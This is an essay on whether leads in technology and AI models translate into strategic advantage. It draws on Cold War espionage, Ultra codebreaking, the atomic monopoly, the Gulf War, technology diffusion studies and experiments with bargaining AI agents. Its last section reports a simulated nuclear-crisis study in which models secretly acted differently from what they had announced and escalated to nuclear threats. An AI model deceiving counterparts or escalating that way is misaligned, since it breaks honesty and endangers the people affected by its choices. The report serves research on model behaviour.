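Walker, Pelton, Ames and Hanssen all approached the Soviet side themselves. The KGB was good at paying, protecting and questioning them, but these cases are weak evidence that it was good at finding spies. Its great recruiting successes came earlier, in the 1930s and 1940s, when many of its agents were convinced communists. The CIA had excellent volunteers too, such as the radar engineer Adolf Tolkachev, whom the KGB arrested in 1985.

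### Spying on the computer industry

The Soviet Union also used its spies to reduce the computing lead. Leese describes how a policy of buying and stealing Western machines grew after 1970, when domestic factories could not meet the plan. Soviet engineers based their Ryad computers on the IBM System/360, and theft saved them much of the cost of research. Western governments kept a list of more than 500 restricted exports. When they sold powerful computers, they could station inspectors in the Soviet Union who were authorized to reduce a machine's power if it exceeded the contract's limit.

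This policy made the followers dependent on the leader. Soviet planners cut back most of their independent computer development because the West seemed willing to supply what they needed, and the copied machines tied them to American designs and English-language software. If copying a machine takes seven years, a country that relies on copying stays seven years behind even if it can steal every design. Despite the theft, the lags in the table did not shrink between the 1960s and the 1980s, though they might have grown faster without it.

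An American panel led by the industrialist J. Fred Bucy argued in 1976 that taking a stolen computer apart was an inefficient way to learn how to make one. The panel worried more that Soviet engineers would learn to design computers by operating and maintaining advanced machines for years. On this view, a legal sale that included training and service could teach them more than a stolen machine would.

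In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who worked on collecting foreign technology, began passing documents to French intelligence. They became known as the Farewell dossier, after the code name the French gave him. The dossier showed what the KGB had stolen and what it still wanted. The CIA used this information to plant misleading documents, some of which, by Leese's account, persuaded the KGB that American scientists had solved the main problems of a laser weapon against missiles, though the technology was in its infancy.

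A human spy inside the Soviet programme exposed it, which no American computer had done. Once the KGB's customers knew that some of their stolen designs might be false, they had reason to test all of them, and testing used up time that the theft was supposed to save.

### Two secret leads in mathematics

Western agencies also had leads in knowledge, which are easier to date than leads in machinery because outsiders later made the same discoveries. By 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British code-breaking agency, had worked out that two people could in principle communicate in secret without sharing a key beforehand. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another by 1974. Academics in the United States published equivalent ideas in 1976 and 1977 and named the field public-key cryptography. GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until 1997.

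In Williamson's method, two people agree openly on two numbers, say 2 and 11. The first chooses a secret power, say 4, works out 2⁴ = 16 and sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 5. The second chooses the secret power 7, works out 2⁷ = 128 and sends the remainder, which is 7. The first then raises the 7 received to the fourth power, and the second raises the 5 received to the seventh. Both divide by 11 and get a remainder of 3, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper sees 2, 11, 5 and 7 but neither secret power. With numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the secret powers was far beyond any computer of the time.

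GCHQ had a lead of two to six years and, as far as the public record shows, made no practical use of it. The method needed more computing than the equipment of the day could easily provide, and armies and embassies already had a system for delivering keys. But Walker was stealing keys from that system. With public-key cryptography, machines can agree on a fresh key for each conversation, which leaves no list of future keys for a clerk to photograph. This would have made Walker's crime much harder, but it would not have made the Navy safe, because the machines still need some way to prove who is at the other end and a clerk can always steal the messages themselves. NSA introduced a secure telephone based on such methods in 1987, two years after Walker's arrest and more than a decade after Williamson's discovery.

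The other secret was differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker chooses many pairs of messages, with the two messages in each pair differing in a particular way, gets them enciphered, and studies the differences between the results. Differences that appear more often than they would by chance give clues to the key. IBM researchers knew of the technique by 1974, when they were designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for American government and business. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept it secret. The Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, about sixteen years later.

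IBM and NSA used this lead. The designers of DES chose its internal tables to resist the attack, and Biham and Shamir's version needed about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) chosen messages to break the full cipher, which made it impractical. Several ciphers by designers who did not know the technique were far weaker. NSA may also have used the attack to break foreign ciphers, but there is no public evidence of this. IBM's researchers had found the attack independently, so in this area a company was roughly level with the agency.

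Outsiders have guessed that NSA led public research by anywhere from a few years to thirty. The cryptographer Matt Blaze (2008), in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, thought the evidence was mixed. DES and a later NSA cipher, Skipjack, stood up remarkably well to attacks that academics discovered only later. But NSA made mistakes with SHA, a standard way to compute a file's digital fingerprint, and with Clipper, its design for telephone encryption.

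Blaze also found a partly censored NSA paper from 1989 about whether to share code-breaking technology with other countries. Opponents of sharing seemed to believe that NSA's advantage in mathematics was shrinking. They relied more on the large gap between what researchers knew and what people outside NSA had put into use. Foreign governments kept using weak systems long after better ones had been published. An agency could therefore benefit from its rivals' slowness to adopt better systems, even if it knew no more mathematics than they did.

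### What the computing lead did pay for

Still, American computers were not a waste of money. Aid's 2001 article *The National Security Agency and the Cold War* argues that NSA's intelligence was essential for knowing what was going on inside the Soviet Union, even though the agency often could not solve the most important ciphers. Aid thought NSA was especially good at using its superior technology to get around such obstacles.

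One way around this problem was traffic analysis, the study of who sends messages to whom, when and how often, which doesn't require reading the messages. For example, analysts followed radio reports about Soviet aircraft to learn what normal activity looked like, so they could notice when it changed. They also collected unenciphered messages, including huge amounts of teleprinter traffic about the Soviet economy and arms industry. Burke writes that this work forced NSA to become one of the world's largest data processors. In the mid-1950s, 37 tons of paper copies of intercepts arrived each month, and IBM's 705 computer made it possible to process data on this scale.

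On 20 June 1956 a team at Sinop, on Turkey's Black Sea coast, recorded the signals that a Soviet missile sent to engineers on the ground during a test flight, which can reveal how a missile performs. In 1960 an official estimate put the number of Soviet missile launchers ready for use by the middle of that year at 35. A study group that drew on intercepts and photographs from U-2 spy planes found only the test site at Tyura Tam and perhaps one to three others. This finding helped end the fear of a "missile gap", which had dominated American defence politics since the late 1950s and might have led to a much larger arms build-up.

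It is hard to tell how much computers contributed to this success. Antennas in Turkey, aircraft, linguists and ships all contributed too, and the United States could place them around the Soviet border because it had allies there. Interception also failed in October 1962, when a U-2 found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba that NSA had not warned about. But in December 1979, American agencies gave specific warning of the invasion of Afghanistan ten days ahead.

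NSA also collected more than it could use, and by the early 1960s it had warehouses full of unprocessed tapes. Joseph Becker had expected problems of this sort. In a 1960 article about computers for the CIA's journal, he wrote that he thought intelligence agencies would need five to seven years, and perhaps tens of millions of dollars, to convert their records, train people and reorganise the work. *We Have Been Here Before* (Malphurs, 2026) compares Becker's article with current discussions of AI and finds that its passages on hardware are badly out of date but that almost all of what it says about training and reorganisation still applies.

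The computing lead may have mattered most in weapons. In the late 1970s the US military was developing Assault Breaker, a system of airborne radar, computers and long-range missiles meant to find and destroy tank columns far behind the front. Leese reports that the Soviet military simulated such a system in a 1979 war game and found that the Soviet plan for a war in Europe would fail if the system worked as claimed. This supports Marshal Ogarkov's reported remark that Soviet arms could not match American ones for a generation or two.

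Ogarkov's remark is imperfect evidence. Gelb published it in 1992, nine years after the conversation, when everybody knew how the Cold War had ended, and Ogarkov had a reason to make the gap sound large, because he was pressing Soviet leaders for more money for modern weapons. But those leaders could see that their economy could not keep up with American rearmament, and they had to take the American weapons seriously whether or not they would have worked in battle. The computers those weapons depended on came mostly from a large commercial industry, which the Soviet Union could not copy quickly or steal in its entirety.

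### Several routes to the same secret

An intelligence service that wants a secret can break a cipher, bribe a clerk, bug a typewriter or tap a cable, and a sensible service picks the cheapest method that works. If breaking the cipher costs $100 million and bribing the clerk costs $1 million, a tenfold improvement in computers cuts the cost of breaking the cipher to $10 million, but the service still bribes the clerk. Another tenfold improvement makes the two costs equal, and every improvement after that makes the secret cheaper to get. A lead in one tool can therefore appear worthless for many years and then suddenly become valuable.

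The defender faces the same problem in reverse. Improving the strongest part of a defence doesn't help if the enemy gets in another way. American cipher machines were probably secure against Soviet computers, but this was little help while Walker was selling the Soviets the keys.

When one side cuts off a source of intelligence, the other also looks for a new one. After the Soviet army moved its secret messages from radio to landlines, the CIA and British intelligence dug a tunnel into East Berlin to tap the lines. George Blake, a British officer spying for the KGB, had told Moscow about the tunnel before the digging began. The KGB let it operate until April 1956, probably to protect Blake. Real military messages continued to flow through the tapped cables, so the West still learned a good deal.

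An intelligence service's skill with people and its skill with machines can support each other as well as substitute for each other. Walker's keys would have been useless without radio operators to intercept the messages, and Venona needed stolen texts as well as punched cards. In such cases, better computers make a good spy more valuable, because one stolen key unlocks everything the machines have stored.

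Spying was an existing Soviet strength, not a response to being behind in computing. Leese traces Soviet theft of Western technology back to 1924, and the Soviet Union recruited Weisband in 1934, before anyone had built an electronic computer. Geography and politics also helped. An American with secrets to sell could walk into the Soviet embassy in Washington, whereas the CIA had no agents in the Soviet Union in Stalin's last years. A rival with fewer openings for spies might have suffered much more from the American lead in computing.

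The surviving record probably overstates the spies' success relative to the code-breakers'. Walker and Pelton were prosecuted in American courts, which made their spying public, while NSA redacts its successes because revealing how it broke a cipher could help others to protect theirs. Any spies who were never caught would bias the record the other way, and the KGB's files are mostly closed. Nobody can measure how much worse American intelligence would have done without its lead, because there was no other Cold War in which the two sides had equal computers. But the lead did not stop the Soviet Union from reading American naval messages for almost eighteen years. Successful spying did not give the Soviet Union a lasting strategic advantage either, since it collapsed in 1991, while Moscow was still paying Ames.

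## Other leads in war and diplomacy

British code-breakers did much better against Germany in the Second World War than American ones later did against the Soviet Union. From 1941 they read many of the German armed forces' most important messages, and they code-named the results Ultra. The records are now open, so historians can often establish what commanders knew, when they learned it and what they did next. This makes the value of a lead in information easier to judge than in the Cold War.

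### Crete: the enemy's plan and a lost island

On 6 May 1941, two weeks before Germany invaded Crete, the British code-breaking centre at Bletchley Park sent out a summary of the German plan. *The Battle of Crete 1941*, a paper on the intelligence, reprints the message. It listed the three airfields that parachutists would try to seize and the order in which other troops would follow, and gave 17 May as the date by which Germany would probably be ready. Major-General Bernard Freyberg had 42,547 defenders against about 22,000 attackers. Richter's *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete* notes that the defenders also had heavy weapons.

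The German parachute and glider troops who landed on Crete on 20 May suffered more than 1,800 casualties and took none of the airfields. But that night the New Zealand battalion on the hill above Maleme airfield withdrew, wrongly believing it was too weak to survive another attack. German transport planes began to land there the next day, at about 20 an hour, and by 1 June Germany held the island.

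Stubbs, in *Indefensible?*, blames the New Zealand commanders. Of the 7,702 New Zealanders in the sector, only 620 were in place to defend Maleme airfield itself, and their commanders were slow to send in reserves. At the other two airfields, British and Australian commanders committed their reserves early and almost destroyed the attackers. Those commanders had an easier task, since about 3,500 Germans landed at their two airfields on the first day, compared with about 6,000 in the area that included Maleme.

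Secrecy may also have limited what Freyberg could do. According to The Spectator (1991), commanders could not act on information from Ultra alone, in case Germany realised that Britain was reading its messages. Under such a rule, an army can know exactly where an attack will come and still be unable to move troops there.

The intelligence was also less complete than its reputation suggests. A summary sent on 13 May predicted that 10,000 German troops would arrive by sea, but only two battalions set out, in small boats, and the Royal Navy destroyed one flotilla and scattered the other. Stubbs reports that the defenders saved heavy guns near Maleme for an invasion from the sea instead of firing them at the Germans at the airfield. The decrypts also did not show how badly the first day had gone for Germany, the news most likely to have prompted a counter-attack. Bennett, who wrote some of the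 signals to Freyberg, thought that historians disagreed about the intelligence and even more about the use the defenders made of it.

Ultra still increased Germany's losses. Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, thought it turned the German success on Crete into a Pyrrhic victory, and Germany never attempted another airborne invasion on that scale. Hinsley had worked at Bletchley Park and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. In a talk with the same title, Hinsley (1993) recalled that people at Bletchley had felt strongly that commanders on Crete misused their work. With more evidence, Hinsley had come to think they were possibly wrong.

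### The Atlantic: both sides reading each other's messages

Britain depended on merchant ships, which crossed the Atlantic in convoys. German submarines, or U-boats, spread out in long lines to find them. The British could send a convoy around the line if they could read the U-boats' orders, and the Germans could move the line if they could read the convoy's.

Each side could do this for part of the war. Keegan (2007), in *The Battle of the Atlantic*, writes that by December 1942 the German navy's code-breakers, working largely by hand, were reading 80 percent of the messages in the main British convoy cipher. They sometimes read a convoy's instructions ten or twenty hours before it carried them out. The table combines Keegan's dates with Hinsley's.

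| Period | British reading of U-boat messages | German reading of convoy messages | Allied shipping losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to June 1941 | Partial | Limited | 282,000 tons a month |
| July to December 1941 | Nearly up to date | Recovering | 120,000 tons a month |
| June to August 1942 | Almost none | Extensive | More than 100 ships a month |
| March 1943 | Often immediate | Extensive | Close to cutting Britain's supply line |
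| September to December 1943 | Regular | Blocked by a new cipher | Less than a sixth of the March level |

Hinsley credits Ultra with saving about 350 ships in the second half of 1941, even allowing for the growing number of U-boats. Germany changed its cipher on 1 February 1942, and the British could not read it for ten months. Losses soared, but the change of cipher was only one cause. The United States refused to organise convoys off its own coast for the first half of that year, which gave the U-boats easy targets regardless of what the Allies could decrypt.

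In March 1943, the British were reading the U-boats' messages again, often as quickly as the Germans were, but still came close to disaster because there were now too many U-boats for a convoy to avoid them all. The Allies recovered within two months by attacking the U-boats around the convoys, with more escorts, better radar, small aircraft carriers and long-range planes. Ultra helped them use these forces well, but could no longer protect the convoys by itself.

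A similar thing happened in the Mediterranean. In late 1941, decrypted Italian messages helped the British sink up to half the ships carrying supplies to the German general Erwin Rommel in North Africa. Germany sent aircraft and U-boats, which neutralised the British base at Malta, and the decrypts lost their value because Britain had too little left to attack the ships with. The decrypts became useful again after the British resupplied Malta, and in October 1942 the British sank 45 percent of the cargo sent to Rommel.

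The official history of British intelligence estimated that Ultra shortened the war by two to four years. Hinsley, the official historian, reasoned that without it Rommel would have conquered Egypt in 1942, the Allies would have taken at least another year to conquer North Africa, and the U-boats would have lasted longer. The Normandy landings of June 1944 might then have slipped to 1946. He was sure, though, that the Allies would still have won.

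That argument is weak in several places. The Allies could have moved ships, aircraft and troops from elsewhere to make up for the missing intelligence. The Soviet army might have defeated Germany before the western Allies landed in France, and the United States had an atomic bomb by July 1945. Hinsley accepted that nobody could say how these possibilities would have turned out. The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* (2017) records his lower personal estimate that the intelligence shortened the war by certainly one year and perhaps two. The historian John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of GCHQ, Bletchley's successor, agrees that Bletchley hastened victory but doubts it did so by as much as some have claimed.

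Ferris also told the BBC, in *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*, that intelligence never wins a war by itself. But Ferris does not think Britain could have won the Falklands War of 1982 without GCHQ, which gave commanders their opponents' orders within hours. These opinions are consistent, because an advantage may be necessary to win a close contest without being sufficient.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

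The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The lag was about four years by the measure that analysts use for AI models, and the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb throughout that time.

The Soviet Union did not act as if the United States could dictate to it. In 1946 it rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. In February 1948 it backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia, and in June it blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they could not carry atomic bombs. The western powers beat the blockade by flying in food and coal for almost a year.

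One reason is that the United States had very few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later. Even the larger stockpile of 1949 looked inadequate to the military. That May, a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The American government was also unlikely to kill millions of people over access to Berlin, and Stalin could guess this.

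The American nuclear monopoly may have had effects that are hard to see, because a threat that nobody has to make leaves little evidence. Stalin never ordered his forces to shoot down the planes supplying Berlin and never attacked Western Europe, though he might have held back even without the monopoly. American leaders may also have felt safer making commitments, such as founding NATO in April 1949, because they had the bomb.

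The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann collected about two hundred cases from 1918 to 2001 in which a state used military threats to demand that another change its behaviour. States with nuclear weapons succeeded about a fifth of the time, and states without them about a third. Matthew Kroenig, who studied crises between nuclear powers, found that the side with more warheads was more likely to prevail. The studies count different things, and neither can count demands that a weaker state met before anyone threatened it.

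The monopoly also ended sooner than the United States expected. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Soviet scientists had help from spies, and they also had the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project that the American government published days after the bombing of Hiroshima. It showed which problems they would have to solve and gave some hints about which methods worked.

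The United States and Britain had also tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. This would have been a serious obstacle to building the simplest kind of bomb, which needs a lot of highly enriched uranium. But poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium, and the stolen American design was for a plutonium bomb.

### Why the Gulf War was so one-sided

In early 1991 a coalition of about 795,000 troops led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait in six weeks. Iraq had one of the world's largest armies, but the coalition lost about 240 people to enemy action, fewer than one in 3,000. The political scientist Stephen Biddle calculated in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that this rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, which was also a quick victory.

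Many people credited the technology. William Perry, who had run the Pentagon's weapons research in the late 1970s, wrote after the war that stealth aircraft, guided bombs and new sensors had given American forces a revolutionary advantage. Some of these systems came from the programmes that had worried Marshal Ogarkov. Aschenbrenner's comparison between the war and a lead in superintelligence also assumes that technology explains the war's outcome.

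Biddle thought the technology mattered so much because the Iraqis made bad mistakes. Many Iraqi crews piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand could not stop an American shell, and the piles showed gunners where to aim. Iraqi units often failed to post guards far enough forward, so the crews had no warning. At the battle of 73 Easting, a single American cavalry troop destroyed about 28 tanks in 23 minutes without losing a vehicle. The troop could see through a sandstorm with its thermal sights, but it would have found far fewer targets if the Iraqis had concealed their tanks properly.

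Biddle had two main pieces of evidence. First, coalition forces that fought with old equipment, including Marines in M60 tanks, also had very low losses, which is hard to explain by new technology alone. Second, Biddle changed one factor at a time in a detailed computer simulation of the Battle of 73 Easting. American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis avoided their main mistakes, and also if the Americans fought without their newest equipment.

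The simulation covers only one battle, and its reliability depends on its assumptions about how weapons and frightened people behave. Five weeks of bombing had also broken the morale of many Iraqi soldiers before the ground attack began. Biddle answered that hundreds of Iraqi armoured vehicles survived the bombing and fought back, and that in most earlier wars this would have been enough to kill far more attackers.

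If Perry was right, a similar lead should work against almost any opponent. Biddle's account implies that it works best against an incompetent one, and that a skilled army with the same old tanks would have inflicted much heavier losses on the coalition. His account fits the details better, because Perry's does not explain the Marines' low losses. On either account, the victory was not a decisive strategic advantage, because Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years after Iraq left Kuwait.

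### What happens across many wars

People still discuss Crete and the Gulf War partly because the results were surprising, so such cases are a poor guide to how often a lead brings success. One could make technology look decisive by choosing the battle of Omdurman in 1898, where a British and Egyptian army with machine guns lost about 50 dead and killed some 10,000 Sudanese. A case chosen after the event can still disprove a rule, such as that whoever knows the enemy's plan will win, and can show where an advantage was lost. To estimate how often leads succeed, researchers need many wars chosen without regard to their outcomes.

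In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle combined statistics on twentieth-century wars and battles with three case studies and more simulations. The side with the larger economy, population or army won only slightly more often than half the time, and having newer weapons was also a weak predictor of victory. Biddle thought the missing factor was a way of fighting that armies developed during the First World War. Soldiers spread out, use cover and fire to keep the enemy's heads down while others move, and commanders hold reserves well behind the front. Modern weapons are much less effective against troops who fight this way than against other troops, for whom they are devastating.

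The case studies test this in battles that other theories should explain well. In March 1918 the Germans broke through British lines without a great advantage in technology, after years in which attacks had gained very little. In July 1944, in Operation Goodwood, the British had far more tanks and complete control of the air, but a deep German defence stopped them after a few miles.

Biddle's theory covers conventional battles on land, so we can infer little from it about nuclear weapons, war at sea or guerrillas. Measuring technology by the age of weapons is also crude, because a new tank may be worse than an old one. And the skills Biddle describes may depend on wealth. Michael Beckley studied hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987 and found that armies from more productive economies fought more effectively (cited in Ding and Dafoe 2021, *Engines of Power*). A rich country may therefore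 have both better weapons and soldiers who can use them.

Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) covers about two hundred conflicts since 1800 in which one side had at least five times the other's strength, measured by armed forces and population. The stronger side won about 71 percent of them, but its win rate fell from 88 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 45 percent after 1950.

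Arreguín-Toft explained this by whether the two sides used the same kind of strategy. Direct strategies aim to destroy the enemy's forces, while indirect ones, such as guerrilla war, aim to wear down its will. The stronger side won 76 percent of the time when both sides used the same kind, but the weaker side won 63 percent of the time when they used different kinds, as when one army seeks battle and the other avoids it.

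This study measures size, so it is only indirect evidence about technology, though the stronger side usually had better weapons too. It also assigns each side one main strategy per war, while real armies change theirs. The weak sides that can sustain a long guerrilla war may be those that already expect to do well, in which case their strategy is partly a result of their prospects. The fall since 1950 may be due in large part to colonial powers losing interest in keeping their colonies.

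Both studies also leave out disputes that ended without a war. Denmark surrendered to Germany within hours in 1940, and many weaker states have given in without fighting. Countries tend to fight when each thinks it has a chance, so a list of wars overrepresents close contests. The near coin toss in Biddle's data therefore understates the value of a large lead, because the country that has it may never have to fight.

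### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Machine guns and atomic bombs have few uses, unlike what economists call general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These keep improving, have uses nearly everywhere and need many other inventions before they bring much benefit. Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies change military power slowly, through hundreds of applications and more productive factories, and that they favour armed forces that can draw on strong civilian industry.

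Their main example is electricity. The first practical dynamos date from the 1870s, but American factories did not get most of the benefit until the 1920s, after they had rearranged their floors around many small motors. Armed forces were no faster. The British fleet had radio in 1900 but only a patchy worldwide network by 1914, and Germany's air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Experts also misjudged its military uses. Magazines described electric rays that would destroy whole armies, while Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and a pioneer of electrical equipment, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military usefulness.

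Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test whether civilian industry matters. The Russian military trained scientists, funded research and pioneered the jamming of enemy radio in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and few trained electricians. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones. Germany could read Russian marching orders and captured about 100,000 men.

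Russia was poorer than Britain overall, which might explain the failure just as well. Ding and Dafoe therefore look at submarines, a narrower technology that both navies adopted in the same period, and find that Russia nearly kept up. The comparison is clever, but it is a single case. Russian submarines also suffered when the war cut off the supply of German engines, so even a narrow technology can depend on foreign industry.

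The delay is long partly because Ding and Dafoe date the transformation to when electricity had spread across a wide range of military uses. Individual uses were valuable much earlier. They quote an assessment that radio intelligence did more than anything else to defeat the U-boats of the First World War, decades before most armies had electrified. A general technology can therefore give one side a large advantage in a particular contest even if it takes half a century to change war as a whole.

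Ding extends the argument to whole economies in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States trained more ordinary engineers, spread machine tools through more industries and became the leading economic power. In the 1980s Japan was ahead in several branches of electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not. Ding attributes this to American firms in many industries making better use of computers. The United States also had a huge domestic market and plenty of natural resources, so the spread of technology was not its only advantage.

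Suppose a leading country takes 20 years to spread AI through its economy and armed forces. A rival that starts seven months later but needs only 18 years will finish 17 months earlier. On this view, a lead of one model generation matters less than a ten percent difference in adoption time.

### Why some forces adopt late

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that the adoption of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Rich countries adopt innovations that are expensive but fit existing habits, while newer and more flexible organisations adopt those that are cheap but disruptive.

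The aircraft carrier was expensive and disruptive. Britain invented it, but the American and Japanese navies learned to build fleets around it, and few others managed to follow. Almost any armed group can afford suicide bombing, but Horowitz found that old groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not adopt it, while many younger ones did.

The US Navy could have had radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to make full use of it. The delay came about because a captain with a radio had to take orders from people on land, not because of money. Ding and Dafoe quote the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor, who concluded that it took a world war, acts of Congress and presidential orders to complete the change to radio.

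In 2018 Horowitz suggested that if civilian companies lead AI development, military uses may spread quickly and narrow the gap between countries, although secret military research or the high cost of computing could prevent this. Ding and Dafoe reply that getting a technology is much easier than using it widely; buying one dynamo, for example, was not enough to electrify an army.

### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

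Ding and Dafoe estimated in 2021 that AI's main military effects would arrive around the 2050s if it followed the timetable of electricity. They allow that technologies may now spread faster, and there are good reasons to expect AI to do so. Electricity needed power stations and thousands of miles of wire, whereas AI can run on computers and networks that most organisations already have. Unlike a dynamo, AI can also help organisations adapt to it, by writing the software that connects old databases, translating manuals and training its users.

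This would shorten the delay but not remove it. Suppose adoption would take 40 years, 60 percent of that time is technical work, and AI does this work ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, adoption would still take about 18 years, because the 16 years of arguments, purchases and changes in command would remain. To cut adoption to two years, AI would have to speed up nearly all of these as well.

If a better model is better at helping people adopt it, the country with the best model may also spread it fastest. RAND's simulations include this feedback loop. Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and spreading it would then matter less than it did for electricity. But a follower with a slightly weaker model would get most of the same help, and might use it more if its officials had fewer objections.

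War can speed up the adoption of new technology even without AI. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and by the war's end its factories were making 30,000 a year. Commanders who had doubted aircraft stopped resisting them when the enemy was flying them overhead. A frightened government might push AI through its armed forces in a few years, but Britain could expand so quickly because it already had engineers, factories and electric power.

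## Controlled experiments with stronger and weaker models

Researchers can rerun a negotiation with a different model or randomly assign workers better or worse models, which isn't possible with historical cases like the Battle of Crete. Most of the differences they have found are modest, though one trial found a much larger difference when the AI worked alone.

### Agents that bargain with each other

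*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025. Each employee told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell or buy, and got $100 to spend. The agents then haggled without human help. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everybody had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

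For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20, so the better model was worth 12 or 13 percent of the price to either side. In one case the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

The people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. Anthropic sells both models and has an interest in showing that the more expensive one is worth it, but the random assignment makes the price difference fairly convincing. Part of that difference may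 come from Opus finding better opportunities, since the agents chose whom to trade with.

Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 differ in size more than in age. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including a much older one, at bargaining over electronics, vehicles and property. When the buyer used DeepSeek-R1, sellers using GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the first ChatGPT, got 14 percent less than sellers using R1. Sellers using either of two small Qwen models from Alibaba got 7 to 8 percent less. Buyers using these weaker models paid only 1 to 2 percent more. These are differences in price, so the effect on profit is larger. If a dealer's costs are 80 percent of the usual price, a 14 percent cut in the price removes 70 percent of the profit.

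*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was, and the buyer and seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The table gives the buyer's share of the gains when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini bargained with each other and with copies of themselves.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
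|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

The stronger model did better as both buyer and seller, but the size of its advantage depended on the opponent. Upgrading the seller to GPT-5.2 added 14 points against a GPT-5.2 buyer and 7 against a GPT-5-mini buyer. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. The stronger seller earned more mainly by holding out longer.

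Liang and Xu told the agents how much each side would lose by delay, and these losses affected the outcome more than the model did. The buyer's share was about 67 percent when the buyer could wait and the seller couldn't, and about 26 percent in the reverse case. Liang and Xu conclude that a company can improve its results by instructing its agent to be patient. That may be harder in practice, because both agents in the experiment knew both figures, while a real opponent would have to be convinced that the agent could wait. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

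General ability predicted bargaining results poorly when the models came from different companies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67 percent of the gains as a buyer against the other two companies' best models, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent as a seller. Qwen3-Max was probably also the weakest of the three generally, so this result alone doesn't show whether ability or bargaining style caused the gap. But greater general ability did not make the Qwen models tougher sellers when they bargained with copies of themselves, since the seller kept 47 percent with the weakest model and 9 percent with the strongest.

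Other experiments have given conflicting results on how much ability helps. Zhu and colleagues found that larger Qwen models got better deals in both roles, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports no consistently strong link between a model's size and its results. Better information doesn't reliably help either. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) describes an experiment in which only the seller's agent knew what the other side cared about, yet the seller's result got slightly worse and the buyer's improved slightly.

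Liang and Xu found the largest difference in blunders. Their three weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19 percent of negotiations, the middle three in 0.6 percent, and the best three never. The two models that did this most often were also the oldest. A lead of a generation or two could therefore give a large advantage around the point where models stop making such mistakes. But a company with a weak model could remove most of this disadvantage with a simple program that checks whether each contract is profitable before the model agrees to it.

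### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

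| Wins against other models | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

General ability did not predict the winner. Claude Sonnet 4 was available by June 2025, well before GPT-5.2, and it won the most games. It usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely.

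With a deadline, GPT-5.2 behaved very differently. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini made a similar mistake twice. It noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real attack, but still predicted no attack.

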